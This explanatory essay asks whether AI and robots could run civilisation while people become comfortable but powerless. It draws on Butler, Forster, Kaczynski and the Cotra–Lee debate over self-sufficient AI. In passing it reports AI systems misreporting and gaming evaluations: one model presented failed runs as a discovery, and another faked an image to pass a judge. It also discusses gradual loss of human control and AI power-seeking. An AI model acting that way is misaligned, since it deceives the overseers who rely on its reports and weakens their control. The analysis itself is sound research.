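# Could AI Run Civilisation While People Become Passive Dependants?

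## What is the scenario, and what has to be true for it to happen?

Passive dependence is a possible long-run outcome of artificial intelligence (AI) in which AI-run systems keep people alive and comfortable, while people contribute little to those systems and have little say over them. It involves no war and, at least on the surface, no poverty. Samuel Butler wrote about a version of it in the 1860s, when the machines were steam engines. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) brought a closely related idea to mainstream American news, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in economies, states and culture.

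Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008) shows a simple version of such a life. In the plot as Quillette's *Robots, Rats and Hoverchairs* summarises it, people have fled an Earth that overconsumption made uninhabitable and live on a giant ship where robots give them whatever they want. After seven hundred years of microgravity and never needing to do anything, the passengers are so obese that they can move only on hover-chairs. At the end they decide to give up the comfort, go back to Earth and try to repair it.

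*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) described something similar a century earlier and in more detail. Vashti lives alone underground in a six-sided cell, where buttons bring her food, clothing, music, a hot bath and the faces of her friends. She lectures, knows several thousand people and thinks of herself as busy, but she has no influence over the system, which everyone calls the Machine. Her bed is too large for her, and complaining is useless because beds are the same size all over the world and providing another size would require vast alterations. When the music develops a fault, she learns that the Central Committee accepts no personal complaints and that the repair committee will forward hers in its turn.

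Forster's Machine then breaks down. Its designers died long ago, each of their successors has mastered only part of the directions they left, and nobody understands the whole. The Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, itself needs repair. Beds stop arriving, the air goes foul, and one day the communication system fails everywhere at once. The Machine had always needed human work, and people had become more efficient at that work while understanding it less. Dependence ends in both stories, but the Axiom is still running after seven centuries, so its passengers can choose to leave, while Vashti's neighbours have no such choice and die with the Machine.

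### Where the idea comes from

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, published in June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, argued half-satirically that machines were evolving as animals had and would one day replace people as the dominant species. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler thought this might be an improvement, since people on the whole treat their animals well, and he gave a reason to expect the same kindness from machines, which would need people to build, feed and mend them. But he also saw that this need could end once machines were able to reproduce by themselves, and that people had every interest in helping them do so. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

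Nine years later he put the theory into a novel, *Erewhon*, about a country that has destroyed its machines. In Butler's chapters *The Machines* (1872), the narrator translates the treatise that led to the destruction. Its author observes that the population has grown so much through steam power that suddenly losing it would bring anarchy. He also reports, and rejects, the view of people who do not mind the prospect of machine rule. They say that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price, that the change will come too gradually to hurt anyone's pride, and that nobody need worry as long as people stay profitable to the machines. A rival treatise in the same chapter defends machines as extra limbs, but its author also fears that an easier life will make the human race degenerate until the body is only a rudiment.

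Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, imagined people becoming comfortable without losing control. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher and, barring important wars and important population growth, the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so. He expected a passing phase of technological unemployment, in which ways of saving labour outran new uses for it. He dreaded the leisure more. Evolution had fitted people for the struggle, and he expected something like a general "nervous breakdown" when it ended. He thought the rich, who already had this leisure, had mostly failed to find anything worth doing with it. As a stopgap, he proposed sharing the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, because for many ages people would need some work to be contented.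 In the longer run he trusted them to learn to live well. The age of leisure has not arrived, and Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* describes the prediction as far off the mark.

The passage closest to the modern argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found it quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and reprinted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admitted seeing some merit in the reasoning.

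Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can, so that no human effort is necessary. Either the machines then make their own decisions or some people keep control of them. In the first case, he writes, people let machines make more decisions as society grows more complex and machines grow more intelligent, because those decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running become too complex for people to make intelligently, and the machines are in effective control, even if people never deliberately handed over power and the machines never seized it. People can no longer switch them off, because doing so "would amount to suicide". Each step looks sensible when someone takes it, and nobody chooses the final state. Butler's treatise-writer had noticed the same problem with steam.

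Writers still use the comparison with domestic animals, but their purpose has changed. Butler offered it partly as a comfort, and Kaczynski used it as an accusation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of how people could lose influence, describes cattle whose food and housing come from systems they neither understand nor influence. Others welcome a similar future. Quillette quotes Elon Musk, who in 2023 described to the British prime minister a world in which AI does everything and people work only for personal satisfaction, though he conceded that finding meaning in life would be a challenge.

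### Dependence, disempowerment and other terms

People depend on a system when they need it and could not replace it. They may or may not also control it. For example, the residents of a city depend on its water supply, but they can vote out the council that runs it.

Disempowerment means losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative form from an absolute one. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, and may grow richer, while their influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for instance because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy. Passive dependence is an extreme case of relative disempowerment.

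*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and have permanently lost every realistic means of recovering it. Neither dependence nor temporary delegation meets that standard. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the objectives, the rules or who holds authority. They can also have meaningful influence without supervising every action or understanding every component of an infrastructure.

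Sienicki and Sienicki express the difference with two quantities. H(t) is the influence people have at time t, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Q is the probability that people keep or regain their influence, given that some hazardous process is under way. Nobody has a calibrated way to measure H, and they offer it only as shorthand. The distinction is still useful, since a society could spend decades at a low H, with machines deciding nearly everything, and have a high Q because it had kept the laws, knowledge and spare capacity needed to change that arrangement.

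Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what some person or group wants. The definition doesn't specify whose wants count, so a system can be well aligned with its owner but badly aligned with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to economies and states, which satisfy people's wants to varying degrees.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do all economically valuable work. AI systems run on computing capacity, or compute, so an economy with AGI could add workers by adding chips and electricity. The labour share is the part of national income paid for human work, and the rest is capital income, which goes to the owners of assets. In the United States, the labour share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

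### Outcomes that resemble it

Passive dependence overlaps with several other bad futures discussed in debates about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse by people, AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended, and systemic effects that no single actor intends. Passive dependence belongs mostly in the third group. The paper lists its parts separately there, as mass unemployment, concentration of power and enfeeblement, which means growing dependence on AI for thinking that people used to do themselves. The paper also describes "ikigai risk", after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe and comfortable but lack purpose. This could happen even in a society that still governed its AI well.

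Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive, and it could happen without an attack. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot industries competing for matter, energy and space and driving up prices until people could not afford the necessities of life. Humans would then disappear, much as South American marsupials did when northern mammals displaced them after a land bridge joined the continents.

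People could become passive dependants even if the machines do exactly what their makers hoped. This scenario requires no hostile act and no moment of defeat, unlike the *Terminator* films, in which a computer system judges humanity a threat, sets off a nuclear war and sends robots to kill the survivors.

In power concentration, a few people keep control and everyone else loses it. Kaczynski's passage covers this too, in the branch where humans keep control of the machines. A tiny elite then rules over masses whose work nobody needs. A ruthless elite might exterminate them, while a milder one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. A soft-hearted elite would play "good shepherds", meeting everyone's physical needs, supplying wholesome hobbies and treating the dissatisfied as patients. Life under the good shepherds would feel much like life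 on the Axiom, except that some people would still direct the machines, and others could in principle petition or overthrow those people.

| Outcome | What happens to people | Who directs the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure as Keynes imagined it | They live in comfort | People in general |
| Passive dependence | They live in comfort | AI systems, or nobody in particular |
| Power concentration | Their living depends on the goodwill of an elite | A few people |
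| Absolute disempowerment | They struggle to meet basic needs | AI systems or a few people |
| Violent takeover | They die or submit by force | AI systems |
| Extinction | None survive | AI systems, if anything |

This scenario can overlap with rule by an elite. If the elite provides generously for everyone else but never consults them, most people live in passive dependence on a system that others control.

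### The argument in six premises

Stated in full, the case for passive dependence rests on six claims.

1. AI, together with robots, can do all the work that a civilisation needs.
2. Human work then loses its economic importance.
3. People still receive what they need for a comfortable life.
4. People do not direct the systems that provide for them.
5. People lose their skills and their drive.
6. The condition lasts.

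The claim about work covers physical labour as well as software, because someone or something has to mine the copper, repair the power lines and build the next generation of robots. In its strongest form, the claim describes AI that, unlike Forster's Machine, is self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems with their own chips, power plants, factories and robots could maintain and copy themselves if every human died.

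Human work stays important, even if machines could do it, as long as people are still paid to produce much of the economy's output. If the second premise holds, the labour share (the fraction of the economy's income that goes to workers) falls towards zero.

People must then get their support from something other than wages. They might own assets, or governments might tax the machines' output and distribute the money. Moravec, in a passage Joy quotes, thought taxes could support human populations "in high style" on robot labour, perhaps for a long while.

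The premise about direction needs to be stated precisely, because control comes in degrees. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, illustrates them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it waits for a safe place, such as the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a command and stops at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout. In the first three cases the passenger still sets the aim, however freely the car interprets it. The fourth premise describes a civilisation under delegated control. Yampolskiy notes that this loss of control means people are no longer in charge, but need not endanger humanity's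 existence.

However, people could lose authority without AI systems gaining it. In Forster's "The Machine Stops", a human Central Committee still announces every change, but it is only yielding to pressures whose origin nobody knows.

People can lose skill and drive separately. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. Someone can lose an ability and stay ambitious, or keep it as a hobby and have no wish to change anything. Both skill and drive affect human agency, meaning people's capacity and drive to set goals and act on them effectively. Keynes worried mainly about drive. Kaczynski predicted that rulers would have to engineer the drive for power out of people or divert it into harmless hobbies, which implies that comfort alone would not remove it.

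The scenario can mean that passive dependence lasts for generations or, more strongly, that people have no realistic way back from it, which is the standard Sienicki and Sienicki use. In WALL-E, the passengers of the Axiom are dependent for seven hundred years but eventually return to Earth, so they meet only the weaker definition. Evidence that a society has been dependent for a long time therefore can't establish whether it always will be.

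Some of the six claims make others more likely. If machines can do all the work, human work is more likely to lose its value. If people lose the skills to run the system, they will find it harder to direct it or take it back. The full scenario needs all six claims to be true, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. We can't calculate its probability by estimating each claim separately and multiplying the results, because the claims are not independent. Sienicki and Sienicki give the same warning about their own endpoints.

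### Why provision and control pull against each other

The third and fourth premises are an awkward pair. One says that people go on living well, and the other says that they have lost control over whatever keeps them alive. The probability that both hold is the probability that people lose control, multiplied by the probability that machines still provide for people who have lost it:

P(provision and no control) = P(no control) × P(provision, given no control)

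Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of loss of control is 50 per cent and the probability of continued provision is 60 per cent. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 30 per cent. If people who had lost control kept their provision in only one case out of five, it would be 10 per cent.

Older fiction gives reasons to think the two are related. Butler's machines treated people well because they needed human labour, and his complacent citizens felt safe only while they were useful to the machines. Under the first two premises, that need disappears. Kuno, Vashti's rebellious son in Forster's story, draws the conclusion about the Machine: "if it could work without us, it would let us die."

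Moravec argued that robot industries would price people out of existence in a completely free market. He thought taxation could delay this, though by Joy's account he expected robots to succeed people in the end. A government that can tax robot industries and spend the proceeds on its citizens still directs those industries in one important respect. If citizens control that government, the fourth premise is partly false; otherwise, their income depends on whoever does control it. Votes, property and the power to tax give people both control and material support, so losing them threatens both and may lead to absolute disempowerment instead of passive dependence.

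The two premises can both be true, though. AI systems might be aligned well enough with human welfare to keep providing for people without being asked, like the car that drives to the gym. Human rulers might provide out of kindness or a wish for calm, as Kaczynski's good shepherds do. Provision might also continue out of inertia. In Forster's story, a fleet of air-ships crosses the world on schedule, almost empty, because continuing the service is easier than stopping it.

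If nobody directs the systems that keep people comfortable, nobody can correct them either. When the artificial fruit in the story goes mouldy and the bath water begins to stink, people complain bitterly but eventually get used to it.

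## Could AI and robots keep a civilisation running without human work?

The case that people could become passive dependants begins with the claim that AI and robots can do all the work a civilisation needs. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a milestone called the self-sufficient AI population. It makes part of this claim concrete, because such a population could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Cotra offered it as an alternative to AGI, a term she thought had become too vague to be worth arguing about.

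Ability alone wouldn't be enough. AI might be capable of maintaining power stations through robots while people still did that work. If those people died, the grid might fail before the AI systems could build the robots. Cotra accepts that her milestone depends on deployment, because she expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate production once they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

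### The work that keeps AI running

Much of the work is upkeep. Power stations, cables and data centres all wear out, so robots would have to repair and eventually replace them. If the robots stopped, the AI systems would shut down.

To make more copies of themselves, the AI systems could at first improve their own code so that more copies fit on the same chips, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. Robots would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips with lithography machines (which print circuit patterns with light), and build huge data centres and new power sources. Over longer periods, the AI systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would require science well beyond what people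 know today.

Robots would also have to build robots, down to the motors and sensors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a proposal for starting such an industry on the Moon in six generations of machines. The first makes gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells. Later generations add plastics and rubber, but only the sixth makes all its electronics on the Moon, so the earlier ones need at least some from Earth. According to the proposal, the whole sequence could take just a few decades.

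### What eight billion people would add

A self-sufficient AI population could exist without growing food. To support people as well, machines would have to plant, irrigate and harvest crops, process the food and carry it to every town before it spoiled. They would have to make drugs, perform operations, deliver babies, and lift and wash people too frail to manage alone. They would have to build homes and maintain the roofs, wiring, drains and heating of existing ones. People could still do some of the work of caring for one another, such as raising their own children, and depend on machines for the rest.

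Looking after homes and patients is in some ways harder for robots than running data centres. A company can design a data centre around its robots, with level floors and identical racks, but it can't do the same to an old terraced house or a patient. Forster's Machine avoids part of this problem by giving everyone the same cell and the same bed. Cotra expects quick adoption because AI production is not a highly regulated consumer-facing industry, but that reason applies poorly to medicine, which is one.

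A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, offers a way to measure how far a sector has got. It compares what the sector produces now with what it would produce if nobody could work in it:

loss from removing people = 1 − (output without people ÷ output with people)

Cotra writes that removing people from any major sector would cut its output by 100 per cent, as it always would have. If nobody could do any farm work, combine harvesters would sit idle and people would starve, just as their ancestors would have. AI reaches what she calls adequacy when the loss first drops below 100 per cent, so that machines can keep going, if poorly, without people. At parity, removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people. At supremacy, the loss turns negative because people have become a hindrance, as they now are to a chess computer.

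Cotra reckons that removing machines from farming would also cut yields by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because people and machines depend on each other, so machinery's enormous contribution doesn't mean that farming is close to running without people.

Adequacy would be a remarkable achievement, but it would still be a disaster for people who relied on it. If machines alone could grow a tenth of today's food, farming would have reached adequacy, yet most of humanity would have to return to farm work or go hungry. For eight billion people to live as passive dependants, machines would have to produce much closer to today's full output. Some shortfall would be tolerable, because people would be alive in that scenario and some of them could fill the gaps.

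### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, and in her January post she thought it might happen within five. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

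Cotra's forecast relies on AI speeding up its own development. In the later Planned Obsolescence post, she writes that AI systems may already be close to adequacy in AI research and that parity could follow within a couple of years. Companies would then effectively have millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands, and supremacy might take only another year. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chip making, from far less data than today's systems need. After that, she thinks, the main work left would be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

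Lee argues from experience with machines that already work. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunches along the pavement at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is far bigger now, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why, since the hardware needed no breakthrough. He suspects a mixture of unreliability, repairs, the need for human help and thin profits. Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to remove.

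These are only two examples, both from a period when the software was much weaker, but they show that a robot can work without replacing people. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough robot bodies.

### Hands, joints and numbers

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their brains, while Lee blames their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move precisely in many directions, so a person can pick up something fragile without crushing it. Robots can dance more easily than they can do this. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, and so can't collect the data to train a robot's touch. She also gave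 the usual reply, that a robot might combine cruder touch sensors with infrared, much as self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and laser sensors (lidar).

The AI that controls robots has improved a lot. In August 2025 Anthropic asked employees who were not robotics experts to carry out tasks with a four-legged robot. Its best model at the time could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, which worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team. They add that language models are still far from solving robotics. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the company's account of the model using real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. On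 RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, this general-purpose model also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots.

This fits Cotra's view better than Lee's, since the same kind of hardware became more useful when a better model controlled it. But it doesn't resolve the question of touch, because the model in RoboDojo works from camera images. The simulation also doesn't include wear on the robot's joints.

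Lee also complains that robot bodies wear out. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. If a motor in the elbow fails every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy it. For most tasks, a simpler robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and lasts longer, as long as a person brings it the parts.

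Repair time matters even more without human workers, because robots would have to repair each other. Forster's Mending Apparatus had this problem when it needed mending itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week a robot works 100 hours and needs 10 hours of repair work from other robots. The fleet would then spend a tenth of its working time on repairs. If each robot needed 100 hours of repair work, the fleet would have no time for anything else. The AI systems would also have to produce the spare parts.

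Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from a company called Aitu that separate pieces of fabric in garment factories. They succeed 97 per cent of the time with a single type of fabric and product, and Aitu estimates that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. That success rate is high enough to be useful with a person nearby. But if a garment needed twenty steps, each with an independent 97 per cent success rate and no chance to correct a mistake, only 54 per cent of garments would come out right (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots do individual processes well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people.

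Another robot in Xinhua's report, the G2 from PIABOT Robotics, completed 2,283 tasks at an electronics manufacturer over eight hours without an error. If the tasks were alike and independent, this implies a failure rate below about one in 760, at 95 per cent confidence. That is impressive for a single station, but eight hours is only one shift, too short to reveal a joint that would wear out after a week.

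Cotra asked Lee whether one could forecast robot production by extending the trend once factories were making an adequate robot and doubling output every year. Lee mostly agreed that production becomes predictable at that stage, but said that today's humanoids are not adequate. He estimated that it would take ten to twenty years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots.

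Production of humanoid robots has risen steeply, though analysts disagree on how many manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two counts, 19,100 and more than 22,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, an increase of 432 per cent (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). A Chinese industry body counted over 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's shipments in the whole of 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

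If manufacturers make 50,000 robots in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have made 100 million in total by 2036 and a billion by 2040. If they quadruple output each year, which is slower than the growth IDC measured, they will pass 100 million in 2032. These sums ignore robots that wear out, and few industries keep doubling for that long. Still, they suggest that manufacturing capacity isn't the main reason the two forecasts differ. Cotra's ten years is just about possible if the robots being made now are early versions of robots that could do the necessary work. Otherwise, the years of growth can only be counted from when production of suitable robots begins.

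Lee said during the debate that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, 2026 counts somewhat against him. But he also wanted to see cost and repairability improve, and the evidence for that is weaker. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Economist, names unreliable mechanisms, limited durability and high cost as the obstacles to widespread use. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writes that the industry can build the robots at scale and now has to show that they work reliably and cheaply enough to justify doing so. Carmakers are trying humanoids too, though experts in The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) warn that the efficiency gains may be smaller than proponents claim.

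Robots of this kind may not be the only route. Cotra thinks very capable AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee compares the human body to a bird. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in many respects, but they are far from building one that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Robots may need a technology that repairs itself as living cells do. Cotra takes this to mean that self-sufficient AI could skip the humanoid stage, while Lee thinks it means the work could take decades longer. Neither has much evidence, because no such technology exists.

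### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have never written down, often because they couldn't put it into words. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know particular things about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault.

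Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this tacit knowledge because automating the work is profitable. She adds that AI may also become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do a task badly at first and work out the rest by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that automating the work would be profitable. He expects that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks, so the remaining staff are there to fix a machine in the middle of the night, and replacing them might not make the fab run any faster. Collier points out that American attempts to build fabs keep running short of trained people. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that the shortage of trained people is itself a shortage of tacit knowledge.

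Collier then raised a problem that seems to me very different from that of the fabs. A chip depends on thousands of upstream inputs, from ores to shipping, and companies have less reason to train AI on each of those. Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but later models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from broad training. She expects physical work to develop the same way.

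Current models are weak at roughly this kind of learning. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested leading models on the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI. The models did better at clearly defined tasks than at picking up patterns from examples or using judgement. One had many samples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Another set up an experiment so badly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and then reported the failures as a discovery.

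Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than passive dependence requires, because the experts vanish overnight. A society that hands work over gradually can have its experts train the machines for years. The danger then is that people forget how to do the work before anyone finds out what the machines failed to learn.

### Evidence from work done on a computer

Progress is much faster on work that needs no robot. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The best system managed 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was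 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 made a further gain that Mowshowitz calls large and important.

The index leaves out all physical work. It also leaves out much of what office workers do, because each project arrives with a written brief and the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over whole digital professions. In October the leading models met 65 per cent of the standard for employees on Epoch's own tasks, and Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every piece of work. They had already removed one task, making basic charts, because AI could do it. In November Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest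 models also fell short.

An economy without human workers would also need machines that reliably detect when other machines have done a job badly. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of human judges, it ranked the AI models in roughly the right order but put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 per cent, when the true rate was 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could detect only by opening the underlying 3D model.

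The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI could do non-physical work. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting events. They considered AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening before 2039 and a 75 per cent chance before 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

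Multiplying the experts' figures gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Cotra's forecast of better than even odds by 2036 is far more aggressive, especially as it includes physical work. The two milestones don't match exactly, since a self-sufficient AI population would not need some human skills, such as divorce law.

The panel answered in April and May, before the Remote Labor Index scores jumped, and at least one of its short-term forecasts soon looked too low. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows a group of other forecasters, and everyone in it who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier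 date. In 2025 most had moved their dates later, so the recent revisions are a poor guide to which way the next one will go.

### How many people would still be needed?

Cotra suspects that milestones short of full self-sufficiency will matter more for policy. One would be a large fall in the number of people that an AI population still needs. She guesses that the number is tens of millions today, and Lee agrees. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain of production, from mines to data centres, and track how the number falls. If it dropped to a few thousand, an AI system trying to seize power might need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

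Cotra can imagine a civilisation with millions of robots and only thousands of people. Lee disagrees, because the tasks left for people are scattered. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a building to connect one. Robots may do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but if the last 1 per cent needs a person, that person has to be in Chile. Lee estimates that all such places together would need millions of people, or perhaps tens or hundreds of millions.

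Lee's objection is strong against self-sufficient AI but weak against passive dependence. If eighty million people, 1 per cent of the world's population, kept everything going, the other 99 per cent could be as idle as the passengers in *WALL-E*. It would take more people if machines had to look after eight billion humans as well as themselves. Companies might also expand production until the last 1 per cent of each job, still done by people, employed a great many of them.

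Lee also describes a society in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and people do the physical work. They wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Warehouse workers whose headsets direct them to the next shelf already work a little like this.

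People in Lee's society would be dependent even though they worked all day, and they would have no more say than Vashti does in Forster's story. The evidence from 2026 makes this order of events more plausible than the one in *WALL-E*, since AI is improving faster at screen work than robots are at factory work. But people in Lee's society could still withhold physical labour that the system needs, which the passengers on the Axiom cannot do.

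## Would people still have paid work?

The second premise of the case for passive dependence is that human work loses its economic importance once machines can do the same jobs. Workers who take orders from an AI through an earpiece can still strike, but a strike only works if the employer needs them, and it isn't obvious that anyone would pay a person to do a job a machine can do. Economic importance can be measured by the wage, meaning what an hour of work will buy, or by the labour share, meaning the share of national income that goes to workers. Wages can hold steady or even rise while the labour share collapses, so economists who seem to disagree about AI and jobs are often talking about different measures.

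### Comparative advantage

The usual reason for expecting people to keep working is comparative advantage, a principle of trade that goes back to the economist David Ricardo. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work by doing it than someone else would, even if that other person is better at the task.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system with a robot body can review 60 contracts or cook 6 meals in an hour, while a person can review 1 contract or cook 3 meals. The AI is better at both. But in the time it takes to cook one meal, the AI could review 10 contracts, while the person could review only a third of one. If someone wants 6 meals and the AI spends an hour cooking them, 60 contracts go unreviewed. If the person spends two hours cooking them instead, only the 2 contracts that the person could have reviewed go unreviewed. Both sides gain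 if they trade meals for contract reviews at any rate between a third of a contract and 10 contracts per meal.

This reasoning is correct, but it barely narrows down the wage. The person cooks 3 meals an hour, so an hour's work could earn the equivalent of anything from 1 contract to 30. If AI systems are plentiful, some of them will be cooking too, and the price of a meal will settle at the 10 contracts an AI could get through in the time it takes to cook one. An hour of human cooking is then worth 30 contracts, or half an hour of AI time. The cook can earn $20 an hour if AI time rents for $40 an hour, but only 20 cents if it rents for 40 cents. The comparative advantage is the same in both cases, and trade is still worthwhile, but whether anyone can live on 20 cents an hour depends on what food and housing cost by then.

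The example also ignores the difficulty of people and AIs working together. In a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that it would be hard to fit people into production designed for AI workers that think thousands of times faster. Trammell agreed, because one slow or unreliable step can delay the whole process or lower the quality of the product. If the AI in the example had to spend half an hour supervising each hour of human cooking, it would gain nothing from the arrangement and the job would disappear.

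### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that they probably will in the long run. Subsistence is the least that a person can live on. Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the three exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. AGI that can replace any worker acts like a huge increase in L, and each extra worker adds less than the one before.

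With invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would cut the wage by 94 per cent. If capital also grew a thousandfold, the wage would only halve, and doubling A would restore it. Wages therefore depend heavily on whether technology improves fast enough. Barnett thinks it could for many years after AGI arrives, because AI would also speed up research.

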